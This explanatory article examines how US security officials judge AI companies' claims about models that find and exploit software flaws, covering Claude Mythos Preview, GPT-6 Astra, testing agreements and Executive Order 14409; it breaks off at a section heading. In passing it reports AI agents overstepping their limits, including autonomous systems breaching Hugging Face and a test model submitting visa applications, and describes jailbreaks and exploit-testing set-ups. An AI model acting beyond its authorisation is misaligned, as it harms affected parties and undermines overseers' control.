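# How National Security Officials Assess Private AI Companies' Capability Claims, and What Rapid Advances Mean for the Balance Between States

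## Why private companies now announce capabilities that matter to states

Private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems can write software, find flaws in it and work through large volumes of text and images, tasks that take up much of the time of cyber commands and intelligence agencies. Governments do not own the systems, and officials often learn of a new capability from the company that developed it. They then have to judge whether the company's claim is true and, if it is, what it means for the balance of power between states.

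In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find and exploit software flaws at expert level. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the programmer never intended. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using that mistake to break in. Finding and exploiting flaws are separate skills, and many flaws never yield a usable exploit. Intelligence services prize exploits for flaws that the software's maker has not yet found, because no fix exists for them.

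If a company's claim is true, anyone with access to the model may be able to use some computing time to produce what used to take a skilled team weeks. Spies gain new ways in, hospitals and power companies face a greater risk of attack, and an intelligence service's secret exploits lose value because others may soon find the same flaws. If the company has exaggerated, a government that acts on the claim wastes the time of overstretched defenders and may restrict a useful product needlessly. Officials have to decide quickly whether to believe the claim, while the company holds most of the evidence.

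### What the company has, and what it publishes

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so it may be unremarkable a year later. Much of the difficulty officials face in assessing these models comes from their generality. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and code, then train them further on tasks such as programming, because customers will pay for the result. As a model gets better at writing software, it also gets better at breaking it. It can therefore become useful for cyber attacks without anyone having requested that ability or written a specification that officials could look up. The developer finds out how capable the model is by testing it after training, so its staff usually know first, though even they may be surprised or wrong.

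The company then makes a public capability claim, which is a statement that a model can do a certain thing, under conditions the company may or may not spell out. The fullest version is normally in the system card, where the developer reports the model's test results and risks at release. The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and decides what to leave out, so it resembles a manufacturer's own safety file more than an inspector's report.

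Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving help it is capable of giving. A model might be able to write an exploit but refuse to. Some users get around such refusals with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. The question of what a model can do therefore has at least two answers, one for the model without safeguards and one for the product the public can buy. An official who worries about theft, or about a rival state building something similar, wants the first answer. The second is the better guide to misuse by ordinary customers, provided that the safeguards hold.

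For an open-weight model, the two answers are nearly the same. The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, including by training it not to refuse requests. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own or rented computers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse and cut customers off. Once the weights are public, the developer can't cut off people who run their own copies, or recall those copies. One advantage for officials is that a government can test an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission.

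### The state used to know first

The US government owned its nuclear weapons programme. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, government scientists measured the first explosion in July 1945, and the public learned of the bomb in August, after the government had used it. The Central Intelligence Agency and the US Air Force also ran Corona, the first American programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Corona returned its first film in August 1960, and the government kept it secret until 1995. The state had a head start in cryptography too, although outsiders caught up. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the idea of public-key encryption several years before two Stanford researchers published it in 1976.

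Private firms also helped develop the atomic bomb and reconnaissance satellites. DuPont built the reactors that made the plutonium, and Lockheed and Kodak worked on the Corona satellites. But they worked under secrecy rules for a government that specified what it wanted and checked what it received. An American official in 1960 might have struggled to assess Soviet capabilities, but he could ask a colleague how sharp Corona's pictures were.

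A national security official today has two hard questions, one about rivals and one about a company at home. The company answers to investors and customers, sets its own release date and has to explain itself to the government only where a law or agreement requires it. It also sells abroad, so the same announcement may reach a foreign ministry and the Pentagon on the same morning. Secrecy and a slow path from prototype to deployment gave earlier officials time to think, but both are largely missing when a company can offer a new model to customers as soon as it finishes testing.

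### Which agency does what

No single agency covers the whole problem. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence (foreign communications and data) and defends the government's classified networks, so it knows more than anyone else in government about how expert hackers attack and how to defend against them. Since June 2026, its Director has also designated the "covered frontier models" that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability, under Executive Order 14409. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the private owners of power, water and hospital systems protect theirs. If a claim about software flaws is true, much of the repair work falls within CISA's remit.

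The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does so for the British government. Neither is an intelligence agency. Both depend heavily on cooperation from developers, and their strength is that their staff work with the models every day.

The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton*). That office is the natural place to combine what the agencies know about a rival's AI programme. The Pentagon assesses companies' claims and is also a large customer. Its central AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, supports the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, so it has its own reasons to care whether a company's claims are true.

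### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a body to coordinate all this, the Super Intelligence Force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his post in full. In it, he gave the force the job of keeping America in the lead and named four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition regulator); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

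The wider membership is senior and mostly political. It includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. The two participants from outside government are the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, once helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice but has no background in the technology industry.

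The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. According to the same article, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due by 12 February 2027. There was no sign of it by early December 2026. The Force can extend its work past the 120 days, or the White House can hand its functions to an agency.

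At that first meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers for a separate risk study, which Sacks will lead. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". The study has no separate heading for AI's effect on the balance between states, which is a little odd given that Clayton explained the Force's purpose by telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

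The members also divided the work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Michael's committee matters most to an official who has to assess a claim, because his job is to design a way for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, and that the four leaders warned companies that week that they would not tolerate late notification.

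Everything named on Michael's list is something that has gone wrong. A model that has become far better at breaking into networks, but has not yet broken into any, does not obviously belong there unless it counts under "other issues". With a channel built for incidents, officials could still learn of new capabilities from a press release.

The Force also has little power to compel companies. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton expects the government and companies to develop the mechanisms in dialogue, and the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to handle any wrongdoing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer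 doubted that it would produce concrete protections.

The Force does have a voluntary accord, which AI executives signed at the White House in late September and Trump calls "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed it (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set deadlines. By 31 December the companies are to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. If the outside auditors do start work, they may in time become another source of evidence for officials, though those commitments don't require a company to show the government what its auditor finds.

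### "AI" becomes "SI"

The Force's name reflects a change in official vocabulary, which Trump ordered on 29 September in Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, so far as the law allows. Trump's stated reason is that frontier systems have outgrown the old term. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence".

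The government uses "SI" more broadly than researchers use "superintelligence", their long-standing term for a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Marine Corps told its personnel in October that SI covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. An official paper on "SI capabilities" may therefore concern a chatbot or an image classifier, so the label is not evidence of how strong a system is. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The term has not caught on outside government, though Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission,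 the US financial markets regulator, would soon make it mandatory.

### The main dates of 2026

- April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- June: a US export-control order restricts access to frontier AI.
- July: autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
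- 3 August: Clayton takes office as Director of National Intelligence.
- 29 September: the White House unveils the SI terminology order and the industry accord together, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports.
- 4 October: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 15 October: the Force adopts its charter, and its 120 days begin.
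- 5 November: the Justice Department announces its own SI task force, its main point of contact with the Force, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes.
- 13 November: the Pentagon renames its AI office the Super Intelligence Office.
- 3 December: the Force and the accord's signatories set deadlines, and repeat the government's view that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

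### The official's task, step by step

An official assesses a company's claim in several steps, and an error in an early step carries through to the rest. For example, an official who assumes that a result for the bare model also describes the public product will overrate the danger from ordinary customers, and may then recommend the wrong restriction for reasons that seem sound.

1. Read the claim: establish what exactly the company says the model can do, under what conditions, and on what evidence.
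2. Get access to the model, if possible before release and with the safeguards off.
3. Test it and work out what the result shows. Outsiders cannot check some claims at all, and the official then has to decide how far to trust the company.
4. Compare rivals, by estimating how long other states will need to reach the same capability.
5. Judge whether a lead of that length would change the balance between states, and how the states that are behind might react.
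6. Choose a response: warn those at risk, repair the software, put the model to government use, restrict access to it, or wait for better evidence.

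## Reading a company's capability claim

A capability claim often reaches an official as one sentence that runs several statements together, and each of them needs its own evidence. Five questions pull it apart:

- Task: did the model find a flaw, crash a program with it, or take over a computer?
- Conditions: did the testers switch the safeguards off, what tools and how much computing did they give the model, and how much did people help?
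- Success rate: how many attempts did the successes take?
- Comparison: better than what? The yardstick might be the company's last model, a rival's model, ordinary security software or a human expert.
- Consequence: what does the company conclude about the world, and would that follow even if everything else were true?

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published three documents about Mythos on 7 April 2026. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them "entirely autonomously". Most of the qualifications of these claims are in the other two documents, a technical post by the company's security researchers and a 244-page system card.

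The three flaws that Anthropic chose as examples differ a good deal in what an attacker could do with them. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets a stranger crash a machine remotely but not control it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is weaker still, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit. Only the third example, a chain of flaws in Linux, gives an attacker complete control, and the attacker must already have an ordinary user's access. The technical post also contains a stronger case, in which Mythos wrote an exploit that gives someone with no login full control of a FreeBSD file server. The model can therefore exploit flaws as well as find them, but the "thousands" in the announcement are flaws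 found, and there are far fewer working exploits.

The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off test environment and gave Mythos a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial findings. "Autonomous" here means that nobody helped between the prompt and the bug report. People still chose the targets, built the set-up and checked the most serious results.

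The run that found the OpenBSD flaw was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000. That run alone cost under $50, but quoting its cost alone is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The total is the figure to use when estimating an attacker's costs, and it is still a small sum for a state.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that partners received a version on which Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block it. The results therefore provide little evidence about a public product with blocking switched on.

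The most quoted number comes from a Firefox test in which Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. The system card describes the test as 250 attempts, so if all 181 came from those, the success rate was about 72%. But the testers supplied the crashes to start from, and the target was Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success also used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When the testers removed those two, Mythos still outperformed the older models. The test is good evidence that Mythos can turn a known crash into working attack code, but it doesn't show that Mythos found 181 separate ways to break into a computer.

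Another of the company's tests had a far lower success rate but may matter more. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. That is about one success per 700 attempts, but an attacker can pay for that many and may need only one to work.

The comparisons are mostly with Anthropic's earlier models. There is much less evidence for the claim about human experts. In the card's section on cyber, the comparison with humans is an estimate that an expert would need over ten hours to complete one simulated attack on a corporate network. The same outside testers found that Mythos could not complete a simulation of industrial control systems or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

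The number of serious flaws is also partly an extrapolation. Professional contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, if the other reports are similar, there are over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of serious ones. But the company sends its most severe findings for human checking first, so the 198 may not be typical.

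When the researchers wrote, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the researchers could not responsibly publish the details. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the documents they withheld. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against the fingerprint from April. A match proves that the company had the document then, but not that its contents are correct. The company promised release within 135 days of reporting each flaw. For flaws reported by 7 April, that deadline had passed by 20 August, so officials can now check whether the company kept its promise.

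Anthropic drew conclusions that go well beyond any of these tests. It predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors, warned of severe fallout for economies and national security, and argued that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. These conclusions may be right, but a success rate on Firefox does not help estimate how fast China will catch up, and an official should treat them as the opinions of an interested party.

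### GPT-6 Astra and the word "Critical"

OpenAI made its claim by rating a model on its own scale, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. An internal advisory group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves.

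OpenAI's wording on Astra hardened over four weeks:

- 7 August: OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).
- 18 August: Astra "may meet" the threshold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)).
- 1 September: "We now believe Astra meets" it (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).
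- 3 September, the day of release: Astra is "our first model to reach the Critical level" (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

The statement of 7 August was a precautionary classification. OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary results, had reached its conclusion the night before, and was still testing. It could honestly have written "cannot rule out" whether the chance that the model was Critical was 10% or 90%. If failing to guard a Critical model would do 20 times as much harm as taking the precautions, they are worth taking at any probability above 5%. The classification could therefore be a sensible decision even if the chance was low, and an official would be wrong to read it as a finding that the model was likely to be Critical.

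OpenAI had used similar wording before. In December 2025, its *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'", the level below Critical, but that sentence didn't report a test of any model.

By September OpenAI did have measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which company experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well defended. They gave it the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to delegate to, but were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the public version. Its successful attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI also reported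 a perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory.

Whether this satisfies the definition is a matter of judgement. A browser and an operating system are serious targets, but two may not count as "many". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its tests, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group. Both sets of results can be true, since the targets and set-ups differed. An official can therefore be confident that Astra is a large step up from the previous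 model, but much less confident that it can get into any particular well-run network.

The label also causes confusion about release. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly, yet OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after giving it that label. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI says it now has them. "Critical" therefore describes the model's underlying ability, while the decision to release it depends on a separate claim that the safeguards work. The results on newer flaws in *Path to Astra* came from the version for vetted defenders, not the one ordinary customers get.

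Such distinctions are usually lost when others repeat a claim. Thailand's national computer emergency team reported OpenAI's stated belief under a headline in which the company "confirms" the capability (ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026)). California's cybersecurity centre attributed much of its April bulletin on Mythos to Anthropic, but in places stated the company's claims as fact (Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026)). The bulletin cited no government test and got the launch date wrong by a week. A busy official might count it as a second source, although it repeats the company's own claims.

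### Why a company might overstate, or understate

A dramatic claim can raise a company's valuation and attract customers. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos and published the prices they would pay afterwards. A claim can also influence regulation. If officials believe that frontier models are dangerous, they may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or rely on those companies for advice about the rules. A company can benefit in these ways without anyone lying. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff made several claims that Mythos had delivered a major research contribution by itself, and Anthropic admits in the system card that each one looked less significant when somebody followed it up.

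Companies also have reasons to understate a capability, since admitting to a dangerous one can mean delays and extra safeguards. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, although the Hugging Face breach prompted these measures as much as Astra's abilities did. Declaring a model dangerous also gives evidence to anyone who later sues over the damage, and it invites the government to restrict the product, as happened in June. Understatement is probably the worse problem for an official, because an exaggerated claim at least prompts someone to check.

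One way to account for these motives is to look at what the company gave up to make its claim. A company with a mediocre model can write the same press release as a company with a remarkable one. An action is evidence for a claim if it would be a worse bargain for a company whose claim is false. Withholding a product is a fairly good example. A company with a dangerous model avoids blame and lawsuits by holding it back, whereas a company with an ordinary one gives up sales and gets only publicity in return. Anthropic says its own safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, so withholding it was a choice.

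The company gave up less than it seems by holding the capability back, though, because it got enormous attention, kept large customers as partners and planned to charge them later. It also held the capability back only until June, when it released Claude Fable 5, which the article *Behold Mythos!* describes as a public version with safeguards. And a company's willingness to make a sacrifice is evidence that it believes its claim, but the claim could still be wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that Anthropic turned down real power by not using or selling the exploits, but he also recalls GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI held back over fears of misuse and that turned out to be harmless.

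A company's admissions against its own interest are also more credible, because it gains little by making them up. For example, OpenAI warned that its perfect score may be inflated, and Anthropic reported that Mythos failed an industrial simulation.

Some critics called the Mythos claims marketing. They had a point about the system card, whose seven pages on cyber never compare the model with fuzzers, the automated tools that already find flaws by feeding programs random input. Still, maintainers have fixed all three flaws in the announcement, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models. A milder criticism is more convincing. According to WVU's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026), the academic Mohammad Ahmad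 accepts that Mythos is a threat but denies that it changes the rules of the game. More tests of the model won't settle that disagreement, because it is about the consequences of the model's capabilities.

### How much should an announcement change an official's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine these considerations. The update depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The inputs below are illustrative.

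Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 cases where a company might claim a capability, the capability would hold up in operational use against real, defended networks. If companies announce the capability in 90% of the cases where it would hold up and 40% of the cases where it wouldn't, they make 270 true announcements and 280 false ones. An announcement therefore raises an official's estimate that the capability would hold up from a prior of 30% to 49% (270 of 550).

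An independent body then tests the model. If 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones pass, 216 true claims and 28 false ones remain, and the probability that a remaining claim is true rises to about 89%.

A test designed by the company is weaker evidence, because its staff can choose tasks that suit the model and stop when the results look good. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's May follow-up on exploit-writing, came from five of the researchers who had made the April claims. The follow-up may still be right, but a false claim is more likely to pass a company's own test. Suppose 90% of true claims pass such a test and so do 60% of false ones.

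| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 30% |
| The company announces the capability | 90% | 40% | 49% |
| Announcement, then a pass on an independent test | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Announcement, then a pass on a company-designed test | 90% | 60% | 59% |
| Announcement, then a failure on an independent test | 20% | 90% | 18% |

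Even 59% may be too high. If the company made its announcement because the model had passed the test, the official has already counted that evidence and should stay at 49%. News stories and government bulletins that repeat the announcement shouldn't raise the estimate either. If no outsider can test a claim, such as one about classified systems, the official may be unable to get much beyond 49%.

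The result also depends on the prior. An official who starts at 10% instead of 30% ends up at 67% after the announcement and the independent pass. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same test report and disagree about whether to act. The 10% false-pass rate is the most doubtful number, since it assumes that the independent test resembles operational use. If the simulated network has no defenders watching it, many models that would fail against a real network will pass, and the 89% is too high.

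## Getting access to the model

Independent testers can settle many questions about what a model can do, but only if they have access to it. Access comes in several forms, and each lets an agency establish something different.

| Form of access | What an agency can establish | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do, and whether known jailbreaks work | How capable the model is when it doesn't refuse |
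| A version with safeguards removed | The model's underlying ability, such as whether it can write a working exploit | Whether the safeguards on the public product hold |
| A copy inside a classified facility | How the model performs with secret tools and against replicas of the government's own networks | What happened in the company's own tests |
| The company's logs and staff | How many attempts each success took, what the company left out, and how the model behaves in internal use | Whether the company has shown everything |
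| The weights | What a thief or a hostile state could do with the model after retraining it | What the company is building next |

An agency can buy the public product without asking anyone, but only after release. The company may also close the agency's account if the user seems to be preparing an attack.

Removing the safeguards probably helps testers most, because when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it is capable of doing it. But the model normally still runs on the company's computers, and an intelligence analyst can't type a secret exploit into a system that outsiders might monitor. Running a copy inside a classified facility solves that problem.

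Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, argues for logs in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An agent may seem to have booked a flight correctly but have made a huge mistake on the way, he says, and only a record of every step would reveal it. Evaluators could also use logs to check smaller details, such as whether the 181 Firefox exploits in Anthropic's test came from 250 attempts.

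An agency can study a model most deeply if it has the weights, but handing them over gives spies a second place to steal them from. Few questions about cyber capability justify that risk. Even with the weights, an agency could get worse results than the company did if nobody explained how the company's staff had set the model up.

### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* (2026). The new agreements brought the total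 to five developers, not including Meta.

Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release and do joint research with the developer. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but the announcement doesn't name the models or give any results. NIST says developers "frequently" supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, which means that they sometimes don't. A model with reduced safeguards can still refuse some requests, so readers of a CAISI result need to know which version CAISI tested.

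The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. Its founding members in November 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department's national laboratories and CISA. An expert on nuclear weapons or power grids can therefore help design a test without each agency negotiating its own agreement with each company.

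CAISI's position has weakened since May. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told it to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let it publish where possible, citing its public work on the weaknesses of Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

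Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Nobody has produced an altered finding, but an outsider would have trouble spotting one because CAISI no longer publishes.

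More immediately, the end of publication leaves state governors, hospitals and allied governments with only the company's announcement. Officials with access to CAISI's results can still use them to update an estimate, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule.

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which the White House published on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a new system for the most capable cyber models. It has five main parts:

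- Benchmarking: the agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
- Designation: the NSA Director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others.
- Early access: developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
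- Partners: developers and the government together select the trusted partners who get the model early.
- No licensing: nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The system covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is consulted on setting up the system, but the order doesn't list it among those the NSA Director must consult on a designation.

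*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision. The NSA is a natural choice because it can test a model against techniques that no civilian body has seen. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own reason to keep quiet about a model that is good at hacking.

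The early access period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. Anthropic gave Mythos to partners in April and released a public version in June, so under the order the government's 30 days could have begun in early March. The order's wording is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that gave the government only two days would still comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026), and Trump walked away from it in May.

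Early access applies only to covered models, but the NSA can hardly judge whether a model is covered without testing it. A willing developer solves this by bringing in a model that is still under development. An unwilling one can refuse access, although it can't opt out of the NSA's oversight (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA would then have to test whatever version it could buy, with the safeguards on, and might place a dangerous model below the threshold because the model kept refusing requests.

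Anthropic decided who would get Mythos, but under the order an AI company and the government choose partners together. The company knows which firms could make good use of the model, and the government knows which power company or water system would do the most damage if it failed. The order doesn't settle who decides when they disagree.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House then declined to publish the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official explained that an unclassified document need not be public, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying an Axios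 report. There was no sign of a published text by early December.

Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions, and a rival state could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. It is less clear why the rules on who supplies what, and when, should also be secret. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release those rules.

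Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. One of the few public signs that the framework is in use came in early September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". OpenAI released Astra 33 days after the framework's deadline, so the government could have had the full 30 days. Altman's remark doesn't establish whether it did, whether the safeguards were off, or whether the NSA designated the model.

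The White House also told developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion looks like a mistake, at least for American open-weight models that might pass the threshold. These are the only models for which a warning before release is irreplaceable, because published weights can't be recalled if a problem is found later. The exclusion matters less for other open-weight models, since the government can download them once they are public and a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test anyway.

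Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government system, or getting access to a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba named no companies and didn't say whether the NSA had received any unreleased model. An agency whose analysts use a model every day may not have been able to test it before release, so an official who hears that "the NSA has access" should ask what kind of access it has.

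Most of what has become public since October concerns companies reporting to the government. On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. Companies are to share details of such incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

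A more substantial example came in early December. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, and that the agencies assessed them jointly with the companies. The NSA also urged the agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption and isolate any system they can't fix immediately (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). In such a case, officials may not need access to the model, because mathematicians can check a method for breaking a cipher by working through it, but officials still depend on the companies to disclose what they find.

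### Britain, the European Union and embedded evaluators

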